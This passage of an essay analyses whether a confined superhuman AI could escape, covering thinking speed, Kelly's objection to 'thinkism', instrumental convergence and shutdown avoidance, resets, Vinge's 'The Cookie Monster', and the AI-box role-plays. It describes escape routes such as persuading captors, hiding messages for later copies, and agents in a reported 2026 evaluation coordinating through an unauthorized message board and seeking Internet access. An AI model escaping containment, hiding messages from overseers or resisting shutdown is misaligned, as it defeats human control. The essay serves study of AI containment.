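Vinge's phrasing hides some of this. Philosophy Now's *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C Dennett*, a review of Dennett's book, mentions his warning that "surely" often marks a point where an author has no further proof, and that rhetorical questions do much the same. "There is little doubt" is similar to "surely", and Vinge uses it twice, once about the escape and once about how soon more intelligent machines would follow after people had built one equal to a human. His example of the dog's mind running at high speed is largely a rhetorical question. The expected answer may well be correct, but he gives no other evidence for it.

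Zhurnaly, a personal site with a rather unfriendly review of the same book, also quotes Dennett as writing that a thought experiment's utility is "inversely proportional to the size of its departures from reality". By that rule, the million-fold difference in speed counts heavily against Vinge's story of the house. But the rule is too strict, since physicists have learned a lot by imagining trains that travel at close to the speed of light. It matters more whether the unreal detail is what persuades people, and in Vinge's story the most persuasive unreal detail is that the prisoner is human.

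Imagining a person in the machine's place is still quite a good way to judge its ability. People know from experience how well other people can plan, deceive and make themselves useful, and a machine at least as able as a person could do the same. But the comparison does not help in judging what a machine would want.

Even on the question of ability, Vinge asks readers only to feel sure they could write the advice, not to write it. Yampolskiy recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, later acted out the scenario in a chat window, playing the confined machine while volunteers played the jailers.

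## Speed: what more thinking time gives the prisoner

Vinge gives a number for only one part of his story, the speed ratio, which he sets at a million. That ratio seems less decisive than its size suggests, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the captors has an enormous amount of time to plan but still has to wait while they read and answer each message.

### Exchanges and the thought behind them

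Suppose the captors take a time *r* to answer each message and the whole conversation lasts for a time *T*, both in outside time. At Vinge's ratio, even a month the prisoner spends writing a message lasts less than three seconds for the captors, so there are about *T*/*r* exchanges. Before each one, the prisoner has *s* × *r* to think, where *s* is the speed ratio.

If the captors work an eight-hour day and take two minutes to answer each message, the prisoner gets 240 exchanges a day. A slower prisoner can have just as many by preparing its next message while it waits for a reply.

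| Speed ratio | Thought before each exchange | Thought in the whole day | Outside time that three years of planning takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 3.8 years | 913 years | 95 seconds |
| 10,000 | 14 days | 9 years | 2.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 11 months | 26 hours |
| 50 | 100 minutes | 17 days | 22 days |

Greater speed gives the prisoner more time to think about each message but does little to increase the number of messages it can exchange. A prisoner who worked at ordinary human speed and spent two minutes writing each message would get through 120 exchanges in the day. A faster prisoner could manage at most 240, and could use the rest of its advantage only to prepare.

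By this reckoning, Vinge's "period of years" passes outside in about the time the captors take to give a single reply, so the prisoner in the house would work out the "helpful advice" while waiting for one answer. That leaves ample time to prepare but no chance to test an idea on the captors and adjust it to their response. A hundred exchanges would give that chance, but they would take 380 years of the prisoner's time, and thinking faster would not make the prisoner more patient.

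The captors can choose *r*, but the prisoner's total thinking time is *s* × *T* however often they answer. Answering once a day gives the prisoner 2,700 years before each exchange, but it doesn't increase that total and leaves fewer chances to use it.

They can also pause the machine, an option that is easy to miss in Vinge's story because a human prisoner goes on living while the captors read. A paused machine gains nothing from their slowness. Ordinary chat systems already work roughly this way, since the model computes while it writes a reply and then does nothing for that user until the next message arrives. The *s* × *r* in the formula is then zero, and the machine has only the thinking time that its operators allow for each answer. Machines that work on a long task without waiting for anyone are closer to Vinge's prisoner.

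Speed does give the prisoner extra exchanges when its captors are numerous or automated, and it helps least against a single careful reader. If a thousand people write to the prisoner at once, the eight-hour day holds 240,000 exchanges, and at Vinge's ratio the prisoner still has 33 hours to think about each. A program that answers in a tenth of a second would allow 288,000 exchanges by itself.

The number of exchanges limits how much a prisoner can learn, as it does in the game Twenty Questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million things, because each answer at best halves the possibilities. A player who thought for a year between questions could choose better ones but still could not distinguish more than that. However, thirty-three perfectly chosen questions would pick out one person from everyone now alive, and captors usually answer in sentences, which can convey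 more than a yes or no. A prisoner with a full day of replies probably wouldn't be held back by this limit. A bigger difficulty is that the captors might refuse to answer the questions that matter, or lie.

### A dog with a thousand years to think

Immediately after the story of the house, Vinge questioned how much speed alone could achieve. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked. At a million to one, the dog would live its thousand years in under nine hours of outside time and presumably still think like a dog. He added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" first.

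The dog example is compatible with the story. The dog fails because human insight is beyond any dog, however long it lives. People persuade each other every day, so a fast-thinking human wouldn't need a new kind of insight to do it. The dog example is a reason to doubt the story only if escape requires an idea that no human could have. In that case the captors would be safe from a weakly superhuman prisoner, but possibly not from a strongly superhuman one.

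Unlike a dog, a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any calculation a computer can, one step at a time. But this is a poor use of the prisoner's speed. Someone who normally did one step every three seconds would, at a million times that speed, do about 330,000 steps per second of outside time, roughly the pace of a home computer from around 1980. An ordinary laptop in the house would add far more raw calculation than that, so if speed makes the prisoner dangerous, it does so through judgment and planning.

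Bostrom called the same idea "speed superintelligence" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes it as a mind that could do what a human does, but faster. This is essentially Vinge's weak superhumanity. Bostrom distinguishes it from collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together, and from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot.

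He illustrates it with a human brain copied into fast hardware. In a passage that the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, he writes that at ten thousand times human speed such a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, which agrees with the 913 years in the table. He also writes that at ten thousand times human speed, a friend's falling teacup would take several hours to reach the carpet. That is a slight exaggeration, since a cup that falls one meter lands in less than half a second, or about 75 minutes for the fast mind. The fast mind would still have a long time to think, but any physical action it took to save the cup would seem just as slow to it.

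Bostrom thinks that each of these forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for example, could use its extra thinking time to work out how to build a better one. If a fast prisoner can study and alter its own workings, it might improve the quality of its thinking too, and its output wouldn't necessarily reveal the change to its captors. Otherwise it has only the abilities it came in with and whatever it learns.

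### How much better does longer thinking get?

Chess gives some idea of what extra time is worth. People who test chess programs have generally found that doubling a program's thinking time improves its play, but that each further doubling helps less. A factor of a million is about twenty doublings. If each added 50 points to the program's Elo rating, twenty would add 1,000, and the program would take about 99.7 percent of the game points against its slower self. The real gain would be smaller because later doublings add less and strong programs often draw.

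With diminishing returns of this kind, the difference between a thousandfold and a millionfold speedup would matter less than it appears to. The first thousandfold speedup is ten doublings, and the second, which brings *s* to Vinge's figure, is another ten that help less. A prisoner with 33 hours to prepare each message might already write nearly as well as one with 3.8 years.

The comparison with chess could overstate or understate what the prisoner gains from more time. In noughts and crosses, a competent player gains nothing from a second minute's thought, because the best moves are easy to find and lead to a draw. Some real tasks are like that, and others may offer much larger gains than chess does. A prisoner with years to spare could learn new skills between messages, whereas a chess program only searches further ahead with the same knowledge. But both sides in chess can see the whole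 board. Dealing with captors is more like poker, where thought alone can't reveal an opponent's cards, although a good player learns a lot from how the opponent bets.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

The writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on February 12, 2045, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He says "not much" happens the next day.

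Kelly's reason is that most problems worth solving need facts that nobody has yet. No one could work out how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Somebody has to do experiments, and on living things these take what Kelly calls calendar time, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster, but researchers have to check them against the real process, which doesn't speed up. Kelly doesn't deny that AI would speed up science, only that the results would arrive in hours.

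A physicist with no new data can sometimes learn more than Kelly allows. Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured more than fifty years earlier. But astronomers had to wait for an eclipse to test the theory's prediction that starlight bends near the sun. Kelly also quotes, as an example of thinkism, a prediction that an AI would solve protein folding in a few hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, but it had learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades determining.

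*A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, in Nautilus, makes a similar objection about the data that machines learn from. Language models have already absorbed much of the text available online. They would next need information such as tacit knowledge, which people have but never write down, and properties of physical objects that video doesn't capture. Learning faster doesn't supply either.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede part of this in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book about the danger of superhuman AI. On the page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare faster thinking to faster transport on a shopping trip. If the trip takes three hours, two of them spent riding a horse there and back, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts it to an hour and 12 minutes, making it only two and a half times quicker.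 No vehicle could make it more than three times quicker, because choosing the groceries takes an hour. But they argue that a more intelligent mind would learn more from each experiment and would design experiments that are faster and easier to run side by side.

Drexler had made a stronger claim along these lines in 1986. He thought experiments would slow an automated engineer less "than one might expect". Engineers test alloys because nobody can predict exactly how a lump of metal will behave after forging and ten million bends. He expected assemblers to remove that uncertainty, so designers could usually calculate the result. They would experiment only where that was quicker or cheaper, or where basic knowledge was missing. In those cases, they could build tiny apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once.

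This answers Kelly if one assumes the assemblers would work, but it helps a prisoner very little. Drexler's engineer avoids the delay because it has a direct connection to a laboratory, which physical confinement removes. The prisoner could still replace some tests with calculation, but its captors would have to run all the other experiments and report the results at their own speed.

Whether this protects the captors depends on what the prisoner needs to find out. Developing a new material or a cure would take many experiments. Finding a way to persuade the captors might take few, because a prisoner who already understands people can use that knowledge, and every exchange is also a small experiment on the captors. Kelly's conclusion, "you can relax", is about technology transforming the world overnight, so someone could agree with him and still think that the prisoner would get out.

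Kelly's objection even gives captors a reason to loosen the confinement. If the machine can't invent much without experiments, people who want inventions will have to let it request some, and they may soon tire of carrying the results back and forth by hand. Connecting the machine directly to the laboratory would save them that work, but it would also remove the delay that Kelly counts on.

Commenters also disagree about how far additional thought helps science even when experiments are available. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claims to have measured significant advances per scientist from four lists of discoveries and found that the number fell by a factor of one thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000. These figures are his own and rather hard to check. He blames organization, since scientists can't read or absorb most of what their colleagues produce. Others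 blame the difficulty of the remaining problems. A researcher who worked on graphene, sheets of carbon one atom thick, says the early experiments were simple and each later one was far more complicated than the last. A fast prisoner would avoid the organizational problem, because a single mind has no colleagues to keep up with, but if the remaining problems are simply harder, it would face that difficulty too.

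Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests that, instead of trading intuitions about such questions, people should pick a specific technology, specify the number of AI workers, their speed and the equipment they control, and then estimate how long the work would take. The same method would suit Vinge's example of the locked house. An analyst could pick one way out, list what the prisoner must learn from outside to use it, and count the exchanges needed to learn it.

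### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is the best-known attempt to show that a fast mind could manage with very little data. It takes place on a version of Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, in a pattern that makes sense only when seen from Earth. They stop after about a month and a half, when astronomers have recorded some four million bits that form a single picture.

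The next picture arrives ten years later. By then physicists have a good theory that the first picture showed objects in a five-dimensional space, and the second lets them start working out the laws of motion there. The third forces a major correction. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Millennia later the pictures show creatures with tentacles, who are trying to teach the humans a sign for "rock". The humans conclude that their universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer and that its builders are not very bright.

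The humans hide their intelligence and plan their escape. Once they can reply, they need thirty minutes of the aliens' time to learn alien psychology and talk their way into Internet access, then about five more to understand the network. They break into servers, send orders to laboratories, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. This takes three days of the aliens' time, which is half a billion years for the humans.

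Yudkowsky wrote the story in response to people who say there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a given amount of data. He agrees that there is a limit, because each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, as in Twenty Questions, but he argues that human scientists are nowhere near it. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might not yet prefer the theory to Newton's.

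A limit on the prisoner's data need not be a tight one, though people naturally assume it is. But Yudkowsky's story supports Vinge's conclusion less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky changed the numbers. Half a billion years in three days is a speed ratio of about 60 billion, which is 60,000 times Vinge's figure. At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, three days would give the prisoner a little over 8,000 years. Yudkowsky's prisoner is also an entire civilization full of people as gifted as Einstein, whereas Vinge's is one person in a house.

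It is also a story, and its author decides that the physicists guess correctly. They work from clean pictures of a world with simple laws, which is close to the best case for learning from little data, and minds are messier than that. A reader commenting on the story at Overcoming Bias, a blog on human reasoning, objected that such clues "radically underdetermine manipulation strategies", because creatures with very different psychologies could evolve under the same physics. The prisoners could know exactly how the aliens' planet moved and still not know what would make an alien trust them.

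This objection seems right about the aliens, but it is less reassuring about human captors. Vinge's prisoner already understands people, and a language model has learned from an immense amount of human writing, including plenty about fraud, seduction and office politics, before anyone confines it. The same commenter granted that an AI able to contact the people of 2008 could do as it liked with them.

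Even in the story, the humans can't finish the job by thinking alone. They read the aliens' physics papers because they need results from experiments they can't do, and they need an alien to mix the vials. Kelly could accept all of that, but he would probably dispute the timetable, in which the chemistry works after three days with hardly any failed attempts.

### Ten thousand times faster on existing computers

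Yudkowsky and Soares now use a smaller number than either Vinge's or the one in the story. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of their book's supplement, cites the first chapter for the claim that a machine superintelligence running on existing computer hardware could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. They add that experiments would take it some time but probably wouldn't hinder it much.

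At that ratio, the prisoner gets two weeks to think while the captors spend two minutes typing a reply. That is plenty of time to write a good letter, but three years of planning would take more than two and a half hours outside, which gives the captors time to discuss what they have read. They are noticeably better off than in Vinge's version, although the prisoner still has far more time to prepare than they do.

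A claim about what a future superintelligence could do on today's chips is hard to test against today's systems. The easiest thing to measure about a language model is how fast it writes, in tokens per second. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Speeds vary a lot with the model and the hardware, but at an illustrative 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 75 words a second, or 4,500 words a minute.

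*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of human speed from nearly a century of research. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, and the recommended speed for narrating a presentation is 160. The paper's figures for reading work out to about 340 to 540 words a minute, assuming five characters per word and one bit per character. The illustrative model writes about 38 times as fast as an advanced typist, 28 times as fast as a presenter speaks, and roughly 8 to 13 times as fast as a person reads.

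A model would need to produce more than 35,000 tokens a second in a single stream to write 10,000 times as fast as a person speaks. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about how fast a superintelligence could think, so this figure doesn't refute their claim, and comparing writing speeds has little to do with it.

### Why tokens per second are not a speed ratio

Zheng and Meister make a more ambitious estimate, that human behavior carries about ten bits of information a second, almost regardless of what a person is doing. A typist who types two words a second, at five characters a word and one bit a character, produces ten bits a second. English text carries so little information per character because the next letter is usually easy to guess, and typists slow down badly when copying random letters. A champion who memorized a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds, before solving it blindfolded,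 took in nearly 12 bits a second. Skilled players of the video game StarCraft manage about 10.

The figure of about ten bits a second is loose. The estimates in Zheng and Meister's table run from roughly 5 for memorizing binary digits to 50 for recognizing objects. Zheng and Meister are surprised by the gap between any of these rates and that of the senses, which gather around a billion bits a second.

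Dividing a machine's bits per second by ten does not give *s*, because the human figure of ten bits per second doesn't measure thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it measures how quickly a person determines which of a task's possible outcomes will happen. A typist's choice of key counts, for example, but not how hard she presses it. A mathematician who thinks for a week and then correctly answers "yes" to a hard question has produced one bit, so her measured rate for the week is close to zero.

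Counting tokens has the same defect. A model may write thousands of them to solve a puzzle that a child solves at a glance, yet translate in seconds a page that would take a professional an hour. Vinge's ratio compares two minds of the same kind, one of which runs faster, so every task speeds up equally. A language model isn't a human mind on faster hardware, so its ratio has to come from timing the model and a person on the same task, to the same standard, and will differ from task to task. The ratio *s* might be 500 for translating the page and less than one for the puzzle, and it is undefined for a task the model can't do.

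A data center that runs ten thousand copies of the illustrative model generates a million tokens a second in total, but each copy takes as long to finish a chain of reasoning as a single copy would. Bostrom would count this as collective rather than speed superintelligence. Extra copies help when the prisoner can divide the work, for instance by drafting ten thousand versions of a message and choosing the best, but they help much less when each thought depends on the one before.

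How slowly people read and type is easier to establish than how fast a machine could think. In two minutes a captor can read at most about a thousand words, with no time left to reply. At Vinge's ratio, the prisoner would have nearly four years to think about a message about as long as a newspaper column, so it would spend that time choosing its words rather than writing more of them. If the captor spends one of the two minutes typing, the reply contains about 600 bits, and a day of such replies comes to 18 kilobytes.

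Better equipment may not help the captors much. Elon Musk hopes a direct link between brain and computer would free people from the slowness of speech and writing, but Scientific American notes that Zheng and Meister's results suggest he would be disappointed. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* is similarly cautious, because a person still has to form a thought before a device can transmit it. Captors could get through the prisoner's messages faster by having a machine read them, but if the machine also wrote the replies, the prisoner would get far more exchanges.

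## Patience: whether the prisoner wants out and can wait

The speed advantage gives the prisoner years to think between messages, but those years bring escape closer only if the prisoner spends them on escaping. Vinge's argument assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, sticks to one plan until it works, and stays sane and capable throughout. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. A prisoner might be able to escape but have no wish to, it might want to leave at first and later lose interest, or it might work patiently for years and then lose its mind.

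Readers of Vinge infer from their own feelings that the confined machine wants to get out. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against this habit with an example from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had given the alien their own tastes, though a creature with a different evolutionary history would be unlikely to find her attractive. A reader who is sure that a machine would hate being locked up may be making the same mistake.

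### The chess robot and its off switch

Later writers looked for a reason to escape that doesn't depend on human feelings. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk he gave in Memphis the year before, Omohundro (2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Nobody has given it a fear of death, but it can't play chess if it is switched off, so by its own standard almost anything that keeps it running is better than letting someone stop it. It also has reason to copy itself onto other machines and to take whatever energy and computing time it can get, because these would let it play more chess. Omohundro thinks it would behave like a human sociopath with an obsession.

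*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves designers some room to counteract them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

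Bostrom's own version is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things, such as survival, unchanged goals and more resources, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He combines this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are right, captors can't assume that a very intelligent machine will be kind, or that a machine with a harmless goal will do no harm.

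Most goals concern the world outside the locked house, where a prisoner that can only send messages has little influence. Its captors can also switch it off or change its goals. Escaping would remove those threats and give it more resources. Omohundro comes close to this argument when he discusses barriers that programmers might put up to stop a machine from rewriting itself. He expects the machine to treat any such barrier as a problem to solve. If it can't change its own code, for instance, it might build a second program to do the forbidden computing. The same reasoning applies to a barrier between the machine and the outside world.

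The step fails for some goals. A machine that wants only to answer whatever questions the captors bring has everything it needs in the house. But modest goals in general are less reassuring than they look. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paper clips. After making them, it could keep checking that there really are 32, and acquire more equipment to check more thoroughly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine keeps going as long as checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. A designer could presumably stop it by making it prefer to use less effort, which is one way to counteract a drive.

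### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, he writes, but he isn't going to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Freedom might likewise be useful to the prisoner but not worth pursuing. The captors may delete the machine if they catch it trying to escape, and if it is doing reasonably well in confinement, it might not take the risk.

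People have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence could get such things with few drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there are few is already assuming something about the machine's desires. This is fair, but years of thought before each message would probably reduce the prisoner's chance of failure whatever the machine wanted.

Gallow also tests the thesis formally. He represents the desires of an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. He then supposes that her desires are drawn at random from all such functions, and asks whether she is more likely than chance (1/*n* when *n* acts are available) to choose a particular act. He finds a bias toward acts that leave less to luck, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later, but no general bias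 toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

Gallow doesn't discuss confinement, but his results bear on it. Suppose Sia, a machine with random desires, gets one outcome if she stays in the house and can choose among three others if she leaves. If the values she places on the four outcomes are independent random draws, there is a three in four chance that she has to leave to get the one she likes best. But a real escape attempt depends heavily on luck, and Gallow also finds a bias against choices that leave more to luck. His results therefore give captors some reason to expect such a machine to leave if nothing stops it, but much less reason to expect it to attempt a risky escape.

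Nobody would choose a machine's goals at random, and Gallow grants that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. He also thinks it fair to ask why the machine needs desires at all, since most technology works without them. A machine without desires would never plan an escape, however long it had to think.

A machine might also have goals and still accept restraint. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up Omohundro's argument by observing that a machine told to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if it's dead. He and his colleagues later described a way around this problem. A machine that aims to do what a person wants, but is unsure what that is, will let the person switch it off because the person presumably knows better. Such a machine would accept confinement for as long as it stayed unsure. If it became confident that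 it knew what its captors really wanted, it might conclude that they were wrong to confine it.

Captors would be relieved to know that a prisoner had no wish to leave, but from outside they could not tell it from one that was waiting, because both would have a long record of good behavior. Bostrom describes an agent that cooperates because cooperation currently serves its goal, and turns on people as soon as circumstances change.

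### Keeping to one plan

Omohundro argues that a machine with a definite goal would try to keep it, whereas people in prison often change their minds about what they want. An agent that loves books would guard against any change that left it wanting to burn them, because its future self would then work against what it wants now. Bostrom considers keeping the same goal more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself or move to another computer. It may not matter to such an agent which copy finishes the job, as long as one still wants to. Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's desires, so this part of the thesis has the firmest support.

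Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. One is that an agent may gain by changing its goals if others can see the change. For example, it could come to value keeping promises for its own sake, so that people would be willing to make a deal with it. A prisoner has more to gain from such a deal than most agents do. Its captors would not believe an ordinary promise to behave after release, because they would know that the machine had no reason to keep it once free. A real change of goals could persuade them, but only if they could inspect the machine's mind well enough to confirm it. Otherwise, the offer would look like more of the machine's "helpful advice".

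Waiting also requires the prisoner to care about distant results. Gallow mentions an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and such an agent would be foolish to spend years on anything. With other goals, success might lose value gradually. Suppose the prisoner values success 5 percent less for each year it experiences. At Vinge's ratio, an hour outside lasts 114 years for the prisoner, so success an hour from now would be worth about 0.3 percent of success today. If the discount ran on outside time instead, the hour would hardly matter to the prisoner. The general argument about goals doesn't determine whether a machine would discount by its own time or by outside time.

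### Burning out and the tape loop

Vinge thought a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though he doesn't explain what would fail. Three weeks outside are about 57,000 years for the prisoner, more than ten times as long as writing has existed.

In a later passage about immortality, Vinge suggests a much shorter limit. A mind whose capacity never grows would after a few thousand years "look more like a repeating tape loop than a person". He cites Larry Niven's 1967 story "The Ethics of Madness" as the most chilling picture of this he had seen. Three thousand years of the prisoner's time pass in about 26 hours outside.

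The two remarks don't fit together well. Taken literally, they mean that the prisoner would become a tape loop within about a day and then repeat for nearly three weeks before burning out. Vinge may have meant that, but more likely he never compared the figures, since only the first concerns a prisoner. They would roughly agree if the prisoner thought 50,000 times faster than its captors, because three weeks outside would then give it about 2,900 years.

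Neither limit prevents the prisoner from thinking of a plan, which takes only minutes of outside time. Waiting becomes a problem if the plan needs the captors to do something slow. If they spent a month testing a program the prisoner had designed before relying on it, the wait would last 82,000 years for the prisoner. By Vinge's own estimate, it would burn out more than a week before the testing ended.

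Extra speed therefore makes the prisoner *less* patient as the captors measure it:

| Speed ratio | Five years of planning | 3,000 years, when the tape loop sets in | 57,000 years, when the mind burns out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 minutes | 26 hours | 3 weeks |
| 10,000 | 4.4 hours | 110 days | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 | 1.8 days | 3 years | 57 years |

If the prisoner thinks a thousand times faster than its guards, it still has its plan ready in two days of their time, and it can then wait three years without tiring while guards change jobs and budgets shrink. If escape depends on the captors growing careless, a much smaller speed advantage than Vinge's millionfold one may be more dangerous.

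For a human mind, even five years might be too long. If each reply takes two minutes, the prisoner hears from somebody about once every four years of its own time. Some people have endured years of solitary confinement without mental collapse, while others have broken down within weeks. A machine need not have this weakness, because loneliness and boredom are traits of animals that evolved in groups. But in that case, the reader's confidence that "you" could do it doesn't show how long the machine would last.

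Vinge writes that to avoid the tape loop and live indefinitely, "the mind itself must grow". He then asks what fellow feeling the larger mind could have for the one it used to be. If the prisoner grows while it waits, it might no longer want what it wanted when it began its plan. A machine that guarded its goals as Omohundro expects could perhaps grow without losing them, but it would also need room to grow on hardware that its captors own.

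### Who controls the clock

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine runs continuously, but if its captors pause it between messages, it has no idle years. They can also slow it down, or save a copy of its state and restore that copy after every answer, which no jailer could do to a human.

A machine restored in this way loses its plans and everything it has learned about its captors, while the captors keep their notes. They can ask it the same question fifty times, changing one detail at a time, and see which version produces a suspicious answer. The fast prisoner in Vinge's house has years to study its slow captors, but each reset would force it to start that study over.

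Resets have limits, though. If the saved copy wants to leave, every machine restored from it will want to leave too. Resets also help the prisoner endure confinement, since a mind that starts afresh every morning never burns out or gets stuck repeating itself. And they erase only what is inside the machine. If the captors have already acted on some of its advice, the results remain the next day.

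### "The Cookie Monster"

Vinge worked through this situation in his novella "The Cookie Monster" (*Analog*, October 2003), which won a Hugo Award. Dixie Mae Leigh is on her first day in customer support at a large technology company when she gets an insulting email that mentions a secret from her childhood. She looks for the sender in other buildings on campus, where people disagree about the date. She and the people she meets work out that they are copies of human minds running on a computer. A professor, Gerry Reich, uses them as free labor and resets them on a schedule.

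How long Reich runs each group depends on its work. The customer support staff run for about a week, including training, because people answer questions best while the job is new. The exam graders run for a day, the surveillance analysts for three months, and two hardware researchers, Rob and Danny, for a year. The longer a group runs, the more Reich has to isolate it. The graders can apparently make phone calls, but the analysts have no phones, email or weekends off, because in three months they would otherwise notice that something was wrong.

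Reich's weak point is that he wants each year's research to build on the last, so he has to give every new Rob and Danny their predecessors' files. The two hide a message to their next selves in one of those files. They put the key to it in the email to Dixie Mae, who brings the email to them in a rage without knowing that it contains the key. When Rob opens the message, he finds a welcome to the 1,237th run of his life. The earlier runs add up to 1,236 years of work in roughly nine months outside, a speed ratio of about 1,600.

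The trick began by luck, with an obscene email that Rob and Danny sent almost at random at the end of a wasted year. Such luck becomes likely over enough runs. If each run had one chance in a thousand of getting a usable message through, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,237 runs would be about 71 percent. Captors who frequently reset a machine therefore need the chance per run to be very small. Restarting the machine from the same state with the same input might produce the same run each time, which would help the captors, but a machine doing useful work gets new input.

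The captives are still inside when the story ends, and they have a growing list of weaknesses in the system, which Rob and Danny designed. Reich has asked Rob and Danny for improvements that might let him tamper with the captives' minds. He therefore relies on his prisoners to strengthen the prison, much as Good relied on a docile machine to explain how to control it.

The novella is no better evidence than the story of the house, since Vinge decides what works. Its captives want to be free because they are copies of people. Bostrom calls this predictability through inheritance, meaning that a machine made from a human template may keep the human's motives, although the copying could corrupt them. A machine built in some other way might read the hidden message and do nothing about it. But whatever his captives are, Reich can't stop passing information in the files from one run to the next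 without losing the research he wants.

### Memory and long-running agents

Ordinary chat systems resemble Dixie Mae's department. The model begins each conversation in the same trained state and has no information about earlier ones except what its operators provide. This is safer but inconvenient, because an assistant that retains nothing between conversations is little use on work that takes weeks. Developers therefore let AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, keep notes and read them when they resume.

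Captors can read such notes, unlike a human prisoner's memories, but they would have to read all of them and notice when an innocent-looking entry meant something else to the machine. They could delete everything except results that a person had checked and rewritten. That would make a hidden message much harder to pass on, but somebody would have to do the rewriting, and the machine would have to relearn whatever that person left out.

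By 2026, groups of agents could work for days and keep records that didn't depend on any one of them. The AI testing organization METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated an OpenAI evaluation from that July in which about 1,200 agents built an unauthorized message board in a software cache and used it to coordinate. Some agents gave up their own working environments to pass information to others, which fits Bostrom's view that software need not care much about the survival of a particular copy. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents also worked hard to get better Internet access because it might be generally useful, without a specific idea of how it would help them cheat.

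This behavior is close to what Omohundro predicted in 2008, and nobody had instructed the agents to do it. This is one case, in which the tasks were accidentally impossible to complete honestly, and the agents seem to have been trying to pass a test rather than to get free. It is therefore fairly good evidence that an ordinary assignment can give a machine a reason to get past its restraints. It is much weaker evidence of patience, because several days of busy cooperation don't show that an agent could hide a plan through a long quiet period and act on it later.

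## Helpful advice and persuasion

A prisoner that wants to leave and has had years to plan still needs its captors to act. It might persuade them to let it out. Or they might follow its plan for their own purposes, without foreseeing that a side effect will free it.

In Vinge's symposium text, the advice frees the prisoner only "incidentally", as a side effect the captors don't foresee. Much of the later discussion is about persuasion instead. Captors can resist persuasion without understanding it. Someone who has resolved never to release the prisoner can listen to a brilliant argument for doing so, fail to find the flaw and still say no. That resolution doesn't help against side effects. Captors who rejected every plan whose consequences they couldn't fully trace would reject nearly everything a superhuman machine could offer them.

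### The AI-box role-plays

A member of a mailing list asked about securely containing an AI, and thought it "a little far-fetched" that the machine would always break out. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that even the best programs have security flaws, and that the machine could also manipulate people.

People often told Eliezer Yudkowsky that they could simply refuse to release a confined AI, whatever it said. In 2002 he began answering them with a game, the AI-box experiment. One player pretends to be the confined AI and the other, the gatekeeper, its captor. They type to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide beforehand, as firmly as he likes, not to release the AI, and the AI player pays him a small sum if he holds out. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20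 at stake. Both gatekeepers let him out. He announced the two games to a mailing list that July in a message titled *AI-Box Experiments*.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a set of rules, several of which protect the gatekeeper. The AI player can't offer him money or threaten him in real life, and tricking him into typing "You are out" doesn't count as a release. The gatekeeper can refuse for a bad reason or for none, and can drop out of character.

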